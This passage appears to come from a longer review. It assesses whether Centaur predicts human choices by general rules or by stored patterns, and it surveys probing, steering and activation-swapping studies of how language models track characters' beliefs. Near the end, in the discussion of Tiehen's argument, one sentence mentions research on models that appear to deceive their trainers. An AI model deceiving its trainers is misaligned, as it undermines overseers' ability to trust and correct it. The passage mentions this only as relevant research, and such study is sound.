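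Centaur's training texts are written in the second person ("You press"), so predicting a participant and acting as one are the same task for it. This makes it hard to tell whether Centaur predicts choices from information about people or, as simulation theory describes, by using human-like habits of choice that it has acquired.

The score is the negative log-likelihood. If the model gave probability *p* to the choice the person actually made, the score for that choice is

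−log *p*

and the total is the average over all choices. Lower is better. A coin toss between two options scores log 2, or 0.69.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with plain Llama and with 14 models that psychologists and statisticians had built for particular kinds of task, including the generalized context model, a well-known exemplar model of how people categorise. If Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the generalized context model, that would count against the exemplar theory of human categorisation, but it wouldn't show whether Centaur stores exemplars.

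| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

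### Could a store of typical patterns do as well?

Stored prototypes could clearly explain Centaur's predictions for new participants in familiar experiments. Centaur was trained on data from many other people doing the same task, and a new participant playing a slot machine usually makes choices similar to some of theirs.

The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage. Psychologists normally fit such a model to each person separately, but here one set of parameters had to serve everybody, while Centaur could use the person's earlier choices to adjust its predictions. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, Binz and colleagues estimated the best score a model could reach given how inconsistent people's choices are. Centaur beat this estimate, which is possible only because the estimate treats each choice as independent of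 the others. When Centaur had to predict each choice without seeing the earlier ones, it only matched the cognitive models, so its advantage in those two experiments came from the person's earlier choices.

The new cover story is a more interesting test. It uses the two-step task, in which a player first picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and otherwise to the other planet. The player then picks one of two aliens, who may give treasure, and each alien's chance of giving it changes slowly. Psych-101 includes this version but not one with magic carpets in place of spaceships, and Centaur predicted people's choices in the carpet version well. A store of typical patterns could do this too, as long as it wasn't tied to particular words. Both versions have the same sequence of choice, journey, choice and reward, and a language model already represents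 spaceships and carpets in similar ways when both are means of transport.

To test the changed structure, Binz and colleagues used a task called Maggie's farm, which has three options. Psych-101 has slot-machine tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The new task therefore falls between familiar ones, where a system that works by resemblance should do well. The large gap between Centaur and the cognitive model is also less impressive because the cognitive model's parameters came from a two-option task, and its score of 0.98 is barely better than the 1.10 from guessing among three options.

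Logical reasoning was the furthest from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out all studies of it. Fine-tuning still improved the score from 1.92 to 1.65, but this raised the probability given to the actual response only from about 15% to 19%. Centaur could have gained this much without learning anything about how people reason, because fine-tuning on any experiment trains a model to favour the permitted answers and allow for people's mistakes. Binz and colleagues showed that versions of Llama fine-tuned for other purposes, such as following instructions, predicted people no better than plain Llama, so the improvement needs human data, though the model may not have to learn general principles from them.

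A further test used six experiments from outside Psych-101, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur clearly outperformed Llama in five. In the sixth, a task with a long sequence of decisions, the difference was too small to be reliable.

Another test used an existing study in which volunteers predicted how other players would act in four economic games. Some of the players were human, and others were artificial agents whose behaviour had matching statistics. When Centaur took the volunteers' place, it correctly predicted 64% of the human players' choices and 35% of the artificial agents' choices. Binz and colleagues count this as a success because the volunteers had shown the same difference. One would also expect this result from a system that compares each player with typical players, since the human strategies are the familiar ones. A rule about self-interest or fairness that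 holds for people but not for these agents would give the same result.

### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole run

In all the tests in the table, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and then saw what the person had chosen. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model can do this well without being able to behave like a person when it doesn't see a person's choices. They distinguish predictive performance from generative performance, where the model produces a whole session and each of its choices is added to the record it uses to make the next.

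Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first machine pays more often until round 50, when the odds reverse. The player notices after a few losses and switches at round 56. Now take a model that knows nothing about rewards and simply gives a probability of 99% to whatever the player did last time. It is badly wrong once, at round 56, and nearly certain of the right answer in the other 98 rounds after the first. Its average score is

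(0.69 + 98 × 0.01 + 4.61) / 100 = 0.06

where 0.69 is for the first round, a pure guess, and 4.61 is for the switch. This is an excellent score. But if we let the model play by itself, the chance that it switches at all in the ten rounds after the reversal is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and it is just as likely to switch in any other ten rounds. It got its good score from the player's sense of when to switch.

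A person's earlier choices already reflect their reasons, so a network given those choices only needs to continue the sequence. It can do this without storing a rule or prototype for how people give up on a machine when it stops paying.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur both ways on three tasks. In a reversal task like the one above, it predicted better than Llama but adapted less when it played by itself. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it switched between the two as if at random. Llama's own play looked more like the proper reversal. However, Namazova and colleagues generated the "participants" with a simple learning formula, so this result shows that Centaur plays differently from the formula, and is only indirect evidence that it plays differently from people. But they point out that people and animals are known to reverse their choices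 several trials after such a change, which some of Centaur's runs never did.

The second task, the horizon task, used human data. Players are told which machine to choose four times and then have either one free choice or six. People with six choices left explore more, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted people's choices well, but when it played the task itself, it didn't explore more with six choices left, or shift from exploring to choosing the better machine as people do.

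Binz and colleagues had simulated the same task with Centaur and reported success. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people earned 52.78, and both showed about the same preference for the less familiar machine. The two research teams measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. A player can earn a normal total and show a normal preference for the less familiar machine without exploring more when six choices remain. If so, Namazova and colleagues used the more demanding test, because the task was designed to reveal the horizon effect.

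The third task was outside Centaur's training data. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the correct category changes without warning. Centaur was much more likely than people to keep using the old category after being told it was wrong, and to abandon the correct one after being told it was right. A four-parameter model built for this test outperformed Centaur at both prediction and generation.

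These failures are evidence against the idea that Centaur relies on a general rule such as "people change what they do when it stops working", but they don't refute it. A model with such a rule could still make a few odd choices that lead it into sessions unlike any in its training data. Success would not have established a rule either. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's runs of the two-step task covered the same range of strategies as people's, but a store of typical sessions could also produce that range.

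### Taking away the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether Centaur uses the task instructions at all. They took the four tasks on which it had done best: two reward-learning tasks, a judgement from several cues, and a gardening game in which the player learns which trees grow well in which garden. They changed the input in three ways.

| Condition | What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive models |
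| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction free | the record of the session, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instruction | the same record, after an order to answer "J" every time | 4 of 4 |
| Context free | only the person's choices | 2 of 4 |

In the first two conditions Centaur also beat Llama on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding had expected a model that understood the task to fall to chance when the instructions were missing, and to always answer "J" when told to. (Neuroscience News reported the order as "Choose Option A", but the paper uses the letter J.) They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, an earlier preprint, had suggested something similar. According to Liu and Ding, it found that Centaur still did much better than the cognitive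 models after the crucial information was removed from the instructions.

The strongest result comes from the context-free test, in which Centaur was given only a string of key presses. On two of the four tasks, it still predicted people's behaviour better than models that were given information about the options and rewards. It must have been using regularities in the presses, such as how often people repeat or alternate.

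The misleading instruction is harder to interpret. In the record, people still pressed various keys and were told what they had won or missed. Anyone predicting the next choice from that record would soon conclude, correctly, that the person was not under orders to press J. Centaur was trained to predict what people did, not to follow instructions. A fairer test would use real participants who had received the misleading instruction, or would look only at the first choice in each session, before the record contradicts the instruction.

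Centaur scored significantly better with the original instructions than in any of the altered conditions, on every task, so it did use the instructions to some extent. Liu and Ding suggest that the original texts may help because they resemble the texts used to fine-tune Centaur. But scores would also drop in the altered conditions if Centaur understood the original instructions and used them.

Liu and Ding's results also don't distinguish rules from prototypes, since "People tend to repeat their last choice" is itself a rule. The results are evidence that Centaur's predictions depend less than one might think on what people are trying to do in each task. One needs that information to apply the belief–desire principle, but not to predict that people will repeat their last choice.

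Live Science contacted Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's findings but had no response when it published. Their original study contains a partial answer. They had checked Psych-101 for signs that Llama had memorised the experiments beforehand and found none, and the tests on new tasks make simple memorisation of sessions an unlikely explanation. Neither result rules out shortcuts that work across many tasks.

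### Prediction without a theory

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues praise Psych-101 but make three objections to Centaur. They argue that Binz and colleagues didn't test it severely enough to show whether it reproduces the effects that matter to psychological theory. They also argue that it lacks the most basic limits of a human mind, and so behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment or when given absurd instructions. Even if it behaved like a person in those cases, they say, it would give psychologists predictions but no explanation.

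The objection about limits bears most directly on what Centaur has learned. Critics in a news report by O'Grady (2025) for *Science* make similar complaints, that Centaur can recall far too many digits and respond in superhumanly short times. Psych-101 includes experiments on memory for digits, so Centaur's training data include people failing on lists that were too long for them. If Centaur had learned that people can hold only a few items in mind, it should apply that limit to lists of any length. Recalling too many digits suggests that it has learned how people perform on lists of the usual lengths. Another possibility is that language models copy lists so readily that this overrides whatever Centaur has learned about human memory.

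*Not Even Wrong* (2025) takes the complaint about explanation further, arguing that Centaur is on the way to a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition, and that the same method would work for almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that didn't come from people. That may well be true, but it is an objection to Centaur as a theory of the human mind. A network could be useless as such a theory and still contain general rules about what people do.

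Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to put a number on the gap between performance and mechanism. They scored Centaur from 0 to 1 on three things. It got 0.96 for matching human behaviour on the two-step task, 0.37 for the range of abilities it covers, and 0.17 for sharing the mechanisms that psychologists attribute to people who do this task. With half the weight on mechanism, the overall score is

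0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

and it stayed between 0.32 and 0.51 when they varied the weights by 30%.

One of those mechanisms is very close to the belief–desire principle. A player who plans works out how good a spaceship is from where it is likely to go and how good each planet is. If the red planet is worth 0.8 and the blue one 0.4, the ship that usually flies to red is worth

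0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

and the other ship is worth 0.52. A player who goes by habit just repeats whatever was followed by treasure. The two differ after an unusual flight. If the "blue" ship happens to land on red and the player finds treasure there, the habitual player takes the same ship again, and the planner switches to the one that usually goes to red.

Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for this mechanism. They accept that it can behave like a planner, but argue that it has no explicit representation of where the ships usually go. They based this on how the model is built and did not examine its activations. On Davies's scale, their argument is a reason to deny that Centaur has an explicit rule for planning, but it leaves open whether a single mechanism in the network combines destinations with values, which would be a tacit rule. They also gave no credit for learning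 from feedback, because Centaur's weights don't change during a session. However, its activations do change, and networks can learn a good deal from their context.

LAPITHS also includes two experiments meant to show how little Centaur's results prove. In the first, other language models did the two-step task without any training on Psych-101, but with a document describing the rewards. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.54, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 about 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur (lower is better). But the document identified which alien would give treasure on the current trial, something no human player could know. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, almost the same as a coin toss. They also had to estimate probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, and they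 call the comparison with Centaur approximate. The experiment shows that a system can get a respectable score by a method quite unlike a person's, but not that general language models predict people as well as Centaur does.

### What is known about Centaur's internals

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur's internal activations with existing brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression that predicts the region's activity from Centaur's activations. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's in every comparison, with a correlation that peaked at about 0.37. The best predictions were for the left motor cortex. Binz and colleagues suggest this is because people pressed the keys with their right hand, which that region controls, and Centaur is good at predicting which key they will press.

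The second LAPITHS experiment was a response to this. Da Pelo and colleagues had general language models write down activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision, and the pattern across regions correlated with the real one at up to 0.93. This isn't comparable with 0.37, because the models had seen an example of a typical pattern and may largely have repeated it. Still, it is a useful warning that a high correlation with brain activity can be easy to get. Neither experiment shows how Centaur arrives at a prediction, because a network that stores typical sessions and one that weighs destinations by values would both have activations that reflect the coming choice.

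On one task, a short formula predicts people's choices as well as Centaur does. Participants saw ratings of two products by four experts, some more reliable than others, and chose a product. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what people were doing. According to its description, people picked the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this scored 181.7 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5. Binz and colleagues then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. They therefore replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new formula scored 71.7.

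This is a good demonstration of what Centaur is useful for, but the equal fit doesn't show whether Centaur computes the weighted average or compares each pair of products with pairs it has seen. To find out, Binz and colleagues hope to use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into simpler components, and maps of which parts of the text the network draws on.

### A test that would separate the two accounts

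Centaur has evidently learned things about human choice that carry over to new people, new stories and somewhat different tasks, so it isn't simply looking up sessions from its training data. But a good part of its success comes from continuing a record of a person's earlier choices, and without that record it can miss effects as basic as people giving up on a machine that has stopped paying out. This looks more like a collection of narrow regularities and typical patterns than a general principle about what people want and believe. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody chose Centaur's training data to make the two accounts predict different results.

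Retraining Centaur on different selections of sessions would test whether it has learned a rule or compares whole sessions. The original training took about five days on a single processor, and most of the data are public. One version would train on slot-machine sessions, some with a reversal and some without, and no spaceship sessions. The other would also get spaceship sessions in which the rewards never reverse, with the same total amount of data. Both would then generate whole sessions of a spaceship task with a reversal, which researchers would compare with new sessions from real players. If Centaur has learned that people abandon an option when it stops giving rewards, the two versions should switch equally soon. If it compares whole sessions, the second version should stay with the old ship for longer, because no spaceship player in its training data had a reason to leave. Both versions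 would start from the same Llama model, so Llama's earlier training couldn't explain a difference between them.

Even if the results were equal, Centaur might be comparing sessions by their rewards alone, like the exemplar model that ignored briefcases. To check, researchers would have to change the activations that represent how rewarding an option has been and see how this affects its predictions in tasks that otherwise have little in common.

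## Finding and altering a language model's record of what people believe

Researchers have run similar experiments on general language models, looking at characters' beliefs instead of rewards. They find activations that correlate with a particular belief, change them, and check whether the model's answers change to match.

### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information off a network's activations. To train one for belief, a researcher takes these steps:

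1. Write many short stories and label each with the fact of interest, such as whether the character believes a certain statement.
2. Run each story through the language model and save the activations from one place in it.
3. Find the weighted sum of those activations that best predicts the label, leaving the language model's own weights alone.
4. Test the probe on new stories.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement about what the jug contains follows the story. One probe is trained to predict whether the statement is true from Noor's point of view, and a second to predict whether it is actually true.

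| Noor saw the swap | The statement names | True for Noor | True in fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | no | yes |
| no | oat milk | yes | no |

The column for Noor has the same pattern as the table for Anna's boxes, a pattern that no network with only inputs and an output can produce. A probe is a network of this kind, so it could not get all four rows right if the activations recorded what Noor saw and which milk the statement names as two separate numbers. When the probe does get them right, the language model must already have combined the two. The last column is much easier for the probe, because in a story like this one the statement is true whenever it names the milk that came last.

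Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes on every attention head in the model. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information to a token from earlier ones. Probes on many heads, especially in the middle layers, could read off the true state of affairs. Most heads were useless for the character's point of view, but probes on one group in the middle layers got it right more than 80% of the time. On some heads, a single probe could tell apart all four combinations of the last two columns.

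A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to how the model works. With enough activations to choose from, it may memorise its training stories. Researchers check for this by training another probe on randomly labelled stories. That probe should fail on new stories. The labels may also correlate with the wording. Zhu and colleagues guarded against that by pairing each version of the story with both statements, so that "does not see" appears with "true for Noor" as often as with "false for Noor".

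Neither control shows that the model uses the information. A large network mixes its inputs in so many ways that some combination of them can be read from its activations without affecting anything the network does later. To test whether the model uses the information, one has to change the activations and see whether its output changes.

### Steering along a probe's direction

The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations. Steering adds some multiple of that direction while the model is working on a question:

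new *x* = *x* + α*w*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the direction and α sets the strength. Researchers also steer in a random direction as a control.

Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral on BigToM, a collection of stories like Noor's with a choice of two answers. These are its scores when the question was what the character believes:

| Steering | Character is right | Character is wrong | Both versions correct |
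| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character, false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The third row shows why probing isn't enough. The probe could decode the character's point of view from some heads, but steering along its direction had no useful effect. Steering along the direction in the last row, which comes from the probe for all four combinations, doubled the score on stories in which the character is wrong.

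Steering also lowered accuracy by ten points when the character was right, as one would expect if it made the model favour the outdated answer in every story. But the share of stories in which the model got both versions correct nearly doubled. Adding the same direction to every story can't supply information about which characters saw the change, so the model must already have had some of that information but favoured the true state of affairs too strongly to use it.

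### Swapping activations between two stories

Steering can push activations to values that the model would never produce by itself. Swapping avoids this by taking the new values from another story:

1. Write two matched stories that differ in a chosen respect.
2. Run the model on the second story and save its activations.
3. Run it on the first story, but at one token and one layer, put in the saved activations.
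4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and see what the model answers.
5. Repeat this for other tokens and layers.

If the answer changes to that of the second story, the information that distinguishes the two stories passes through that place. Researchers learn more when they have a hypothesis about what the activations represent, because they can then choose stories for which the hypothesis predicts an answer that neither story would normally produce. They score the hypothesis by the share of cases in which the altered model gives the predicted answer.

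Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used swaps to trace a belief through a model from beginning to end. They wrote a set of stories called CausalToM. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that person neither filled the container nor could see it being filled. The stories use 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents.

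The researchers mostly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers, and repeated the main experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Of the 15 models they tried, only these three scored above 80% on both kinds of story, with and without sentences about who could see whom. The experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly, so they show how these models succeed but don't cover models that can't do the task.

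### Following Bob's beer through the model

Suppose the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, Llama-3-70B gets to "beer" like this:

1. It tags each person, container and drink by order of mention. Bob is the first person, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink, while Carla, the cup and coffee are all second. The tags for people and containers are in place in layers 20 to 34.
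2. It copies the tags for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", beside beer's own tag. Likewise, "coffee" receives the tags for Carla and the cup. Swaps locate this information in layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their tags to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer".
4. From the colon, it looks back for a drink that carries the tags "first person" and "first container". It finds beer and brings back the tag "first drink", which the colon carries in layers 34 to 52.
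5. Between layers 52 and 56, it looks back again, this time for the drink tagged "first", and brings back the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each of the last two steps a lookback. The model makes two copies of a tag and puts one next to the information it may need later and the other where it will need that information. Attention heads then match the two copies. A head computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*, from the token that is looking, and a key, *k*, from each earlier token. Its attention to a token is proportional to

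exp( *q* · *k* / √*d* )

where *d* is the number of entries in the lists. When the two copies of the tag match, *q* · *k* is large and the head takes most of its information from that token.

A model processes a story before it reaches the question, so it can't yet pick out the details it will need. Tagging everything and looking up the relevant details later saves it from working out every possible answer in advance.

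The best evidence for the tags comes from a swap between these two stories:

| | First story | Second story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events | Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee | Carla fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with another drink |
| Question | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | What does Carla believe the cup contains? |
| Answer | coffee | tea |
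| Tag of the answer | second drink | first drink |

Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the colon in the second story into the first. If these activations contain the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If they contain only the tag "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the first story and answer "beer". After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases they tried. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to both stories.

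Hase and colleagues found that, when editing facts, a change at any of many places in a network could force a new answer. The answer "beer" also helps with this problem, because a swap that simply overrode the rest of the network would have produced "tea".

Other swaps tested the earlier steps. In one, the second story was the same as the first except that Carla's sentence came before Bob's. Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations at "beer" with those at the same word in the reordered story, where beer was the second drink, and did the same for "coffee". This reversed the two words' tags without changing the words, and the model gave the other drink. The swap worked best in layers 33 to 38.

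Next they changed the tags on the people and containers. The answer switched to the other drink when they held the activations at the drinks fixed, but mostly did not when they let those activations update. The lookback account predicts this, because both copies of each tag change together when the activations update, so they still match.

Finally, Prakash and colleagues trained a procedure to find a small set of directions that carries each tag. They swapped only those directions and left the rest of the activation alone:

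new *h* = *Ph*₂ + (*h*₁ − *Ph*₁)

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activations from the two stories, and *P* keeps only the part along the chosen directions. For the answer's tag at the colon, swapping only this part worked as well as swapping the whole activation. The researchers chose the directions using 80 pairs of stories and checked them on 80 others, so the same directions carry the tag "first drink" whatever the drink is.

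### When one character can see another

The same steps would answer the question "What did Bob put in the bottle?", so nothing yet distinguishes what Bob believes from what he did. The two differ once Prakash and colleagues add sentences saying that Bob can observe Carla and that she can't observe him, because Bob should then also believe that the cup contains coffee.

They explain this with a third lookback. The model tags the sentence about who can see whom, copies that tag to the tokens that follow, and later uses it to fetch information about the character being observed. To test this, they took stories in which the character in the question couldn't see the other and swapped in activations from matched stories in which that character could. A successful swap changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

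| Where they swapped activations | Layers in which the answer changed |
| --- | --- |
| The sentences about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, changing either place alone is not enough, but changing both works. This fits the idea that the model matches two copies of a tag in those layers, since changing only one copy means they no longer match.

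Prakash and colleagues think the model fetches the tag of the person being observed, Carla, which gives Bob access to whatever is associated with her, but this is less certain. The model did worse when they prevented the second sentence about seeing from drawing on earlier sentences, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

No character in CausalToM ever has a false belief. Bob is either right about a container or has no belief about it, so the stories test whether a model distinguishes knowledge from ignorance, rather than whether it can track a false belief like Anna's about the apple. Prakash and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in BigToM, which includes false beliefs, and found that the same kinds of swap worked in similar layers. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all of the experiments.

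The prompt also tells the model that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe. The model's success may depend partly on being given this explicit rule, as with the transformers that could add longer numbers when the prompt included the rules of addition. The experiments show how the model applies the rule, but not whether it would have done so without being told.

### Heads and weights that matter for belief

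Another way to find a mechanism is to remove parts of the model and see what goes wrong. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, that did this with open models from the Pythia, OLMo and Qwen2.5 families.

The prompts state what someone believes. For example, one says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. The prompt then asks for either the real location or the one James believes. The model is correct if it gives the requested location a higher probability than the other one.

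To find out which weights matter, the system scored each weight by how strongly a small change to it would affect the answers:

importance = average of (rate of change of the answer's log probability with respect to the weight)²

It added up the scores within each attention head, excluded heads that also mattered for general knowledge, and switched off the highest-scoring of the rest. In Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, the weights that mattered for belief were sparse and belonged to a few heads.

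| Pythia-1B | Where James thinks the final is | Where it really is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 86% | 78% |
| One head in layer 4 off | 34% | 71% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 off | 100% | 21% |

Switching off random heads, or the same number of random weights, had little effect. The damage was specific to these tasks, since the model could still predict ordinary text almost as well as before. The results for OLMo were similar, although in the larger Pythia and OLMo models, reporting the facts depended on the 25 highest-scoring heads.

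Like the results from Zhu and colleagues' probes, these results support the idea that the model distinguishes what is true from what someone thinks is true. They are much weaker evidence that the model infers what people believe. The prompt states what James believes, so the head in layer 4 may simply copy "Los Angeles", and the other three may suppress the copying when the question is about reality. That would explain why removing those three gives a perfect score on questions about what James thinks.

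Strengthening the heads instead of removing them also improved the answers, including on medical and chemical facts that were not used to find the heads. Accuracy rose by 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. But the largest gain, 15.3 points, came in Pythia-410M, where the system had failed to identify a clean set of belief heads. A gain from strengthening some heads is therefore poor evidence that they are the mechanism.

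An automated system did the research. When human experts rated its attempts to reproduce 16 existing papers, it scored between 83% and 92% on four aspects of reliability. Those scores are respectable, but any one of its studies could still contain mistakes.

### Does this amount to a tacit rule?

Davies requires a single mechanism that handles all the inputs that share something. The lookbacks in Llama-3-70B largely meet this condition within CausalToM. The model uses the same layers and directions for Bob as for the other names, and changing a tag there changes the answer in the predicted way. If the model relied on a store of typical stories, it is not obvious why it would answer "beer" after a swap from a story about tea.

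They even do fairly well on the condition that Davies thought networks would fail, namely that the inputs share a physical property. The pattern for "Bob" surely varies with context, but the patterns for all first-mentioned people share a tag, and the later steps use it.

Yet each lookback works by resemblance. If all the keys have the same length, the attention formula can be rewritten using

*q* · *k* = ( |*q*|² + |*k*|² − |*q* − *k*|² ) / 2

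so a token gets more attention the closer its key is to the query. That is an exemplar model with a squared distance, in which the remembered cases are the tokens of the current story. But the features it compares are tags such as "first person", which have nothing to do with what Bob is like or what usually happens in restaurants. At the level of the story, the model applies the same procedure to everyone, and at the level of the attention head, it makes a comparison. As with the hidden unit *H*, whether we find a rule depends on which level we describe.

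Prakash and colleagues found that the tags in BigToM lie along significantly different directions from those in CausalToM, so it is unclear whether one rule covers both sets of stories. The model may have two mechanisms of the same design, or one mechanism that can read two kinds of tag. On Davies's account, only a single mechanism would be a common factor for both sets. Researchers could test this by moving a tag from a story in one set into a story from the other. If the model has one mechanism, its answer should change just as it does when both stories come from the same set.

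With a third person added, all three models still identified each person's beliefs correctly when nobody could see anyone else, and swaps in Qwen showed the same pattern as before. But none of the models was consistently right once the stories said who could see whom. A rule that people believe what they see should apply to three people as well as to two. The models may have the rule but fail to track the tags, or they may have learned something that works only for pairs.

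### From a belief to an action

The questions in CausalToM are about what characters believe, never what they will do, and no character in the stories wants anything. The experiments therefore concern only the belief half of the belief–desire principle.

BigToM does include questions about actions. Zhu and colleagues list scores for several models on stories in which the character is wrong:

| Model | What does the character believe? | What will the character do? |
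| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 19% |
| Claude 2 | 75% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B with the best steering | 66% | 41% |

Guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 usually identified the character's belief correctly but then predicted an action that only made sense if the character knew the truth. Steering improved Mistral's answers about beliefs much more than its predictions of actions. In these models, whatever produces the answer about a belief evidently does not reliably control the prediction of what the person will do. The models are all about three years old, and GPT-4 was already much more consistent than the others.

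The swapping method could test this in a newer model. Suppose a customer wants coffee, and Bob can hand over either container. Researchers would change the tag that makes the model say Bob believes the cup contains coffee, then ask which container he will pick up. If the predicted choice changes along with the stated belief, the model uses the same record to answer questions about belief and to predict action. Researchers should then change what Bob wants and leave his belief alone. A model that uses the belief–desire principle would predict Bob's action correctly after either change, and after both at once.

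### Tiehen's argument that the causal part is missing

The philosopher Justin Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026), argues that no experiment of this sort could find a theory of mind in a standard language model. His argument goes like this:

1. Nobody, human or machine, can learn what causes what from statistical associations alone. They need some causal assumptions to start with.
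2. Standard language models learn from statistical associations and start with no causal assumptions.
3. So they do not understand causation.
4. A theory of mind is a theory about causes, such as that beliefs and desires together cause actions.
5. So language models have no theory of mind.

The first two steps come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates them with church records from Murcia in Spain, where the chance of rain on any one day was 71% higher if the church had held prayers for rain during the month before. The economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, "do" marks something that we bring about rather than merely observe, so

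P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

The association by itself fits this explanation and also fits the view that prayer brings rain.

Tiehen offers a different account of why language models do well on false-belief tasks. People can't see each other's beliefs, so they have to infer them as hidden causes of behaviour. For a language model, the word "belief" is as observable in text as the word "crying", so the model can learn which words go together and use those patterns to answer.

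The lookback results suggest that this account is incomplete. The stories about Bob and Carla contain no word for what either of them thinks. To answer, the model combines who filled what with who could see whom, using tags that don't depend on the names. It may have learned this procedure from associations between words, but that doesn't mean it looks up associations when it answers.

Tiehen can accept all of this, though. The swaps show what causes the model to answer "coffee", but they don't show that the model represents Bob's seeing the cup as a cause of his belief, or his belief as a cause of anything he does. A procedure for working out who believes what could work in the same way without representing causes.

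Tiehen's weakest premise is about training. Besides recording which things happen together, text includes reports of what happened when people intervened, and many sentences with "because" in them. He acknowledges that it is disputed whether a model can learn about causes from such text. He also assumes that people understand each other by using a theory, and sets aside the possibility that they do so by simulation.

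Even if Tiehen's conclusion is right, it doesn't favour prototypes over rules. The rule "people look for things where they last saw them" can apply to everyone, however unusual the situation, without referring to causes. A network could store this rule tacitly and still have no theory of mind in Tiehen's sense.

Tiehen also argues that a model with a theory of mind should use it all the time, for instance by lying, pleading or making threats to achieve its goals. Good evidence of such behaviour would change his mind, but he finds the existing evidence underwhelming. His main examples are from 2023, and he grants that later work on models that appear to deceive their trainers is relevant. But such behaviour is an awkward test of how a model predicts people, since it depends as much on the model's goals as on what it has learned about people.

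A closer test would use Pearl's distinction on a belief. If Anna reaches for the right-hand box, that is a reason to think she believes the apple is there. If Ben takes her hand and puts it on the right-hand box, it isn't:

P(believes right | do(hand on right)) = P(believes right)

Researchers could train a probe for Anna's belief on other stories, then check whether its reading changes when she reaches by herself but not when Ben moves her hand. A model that has learned only that reaching and believing go together should treat the two cases alike.

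## Testing whether predictions follow types of people

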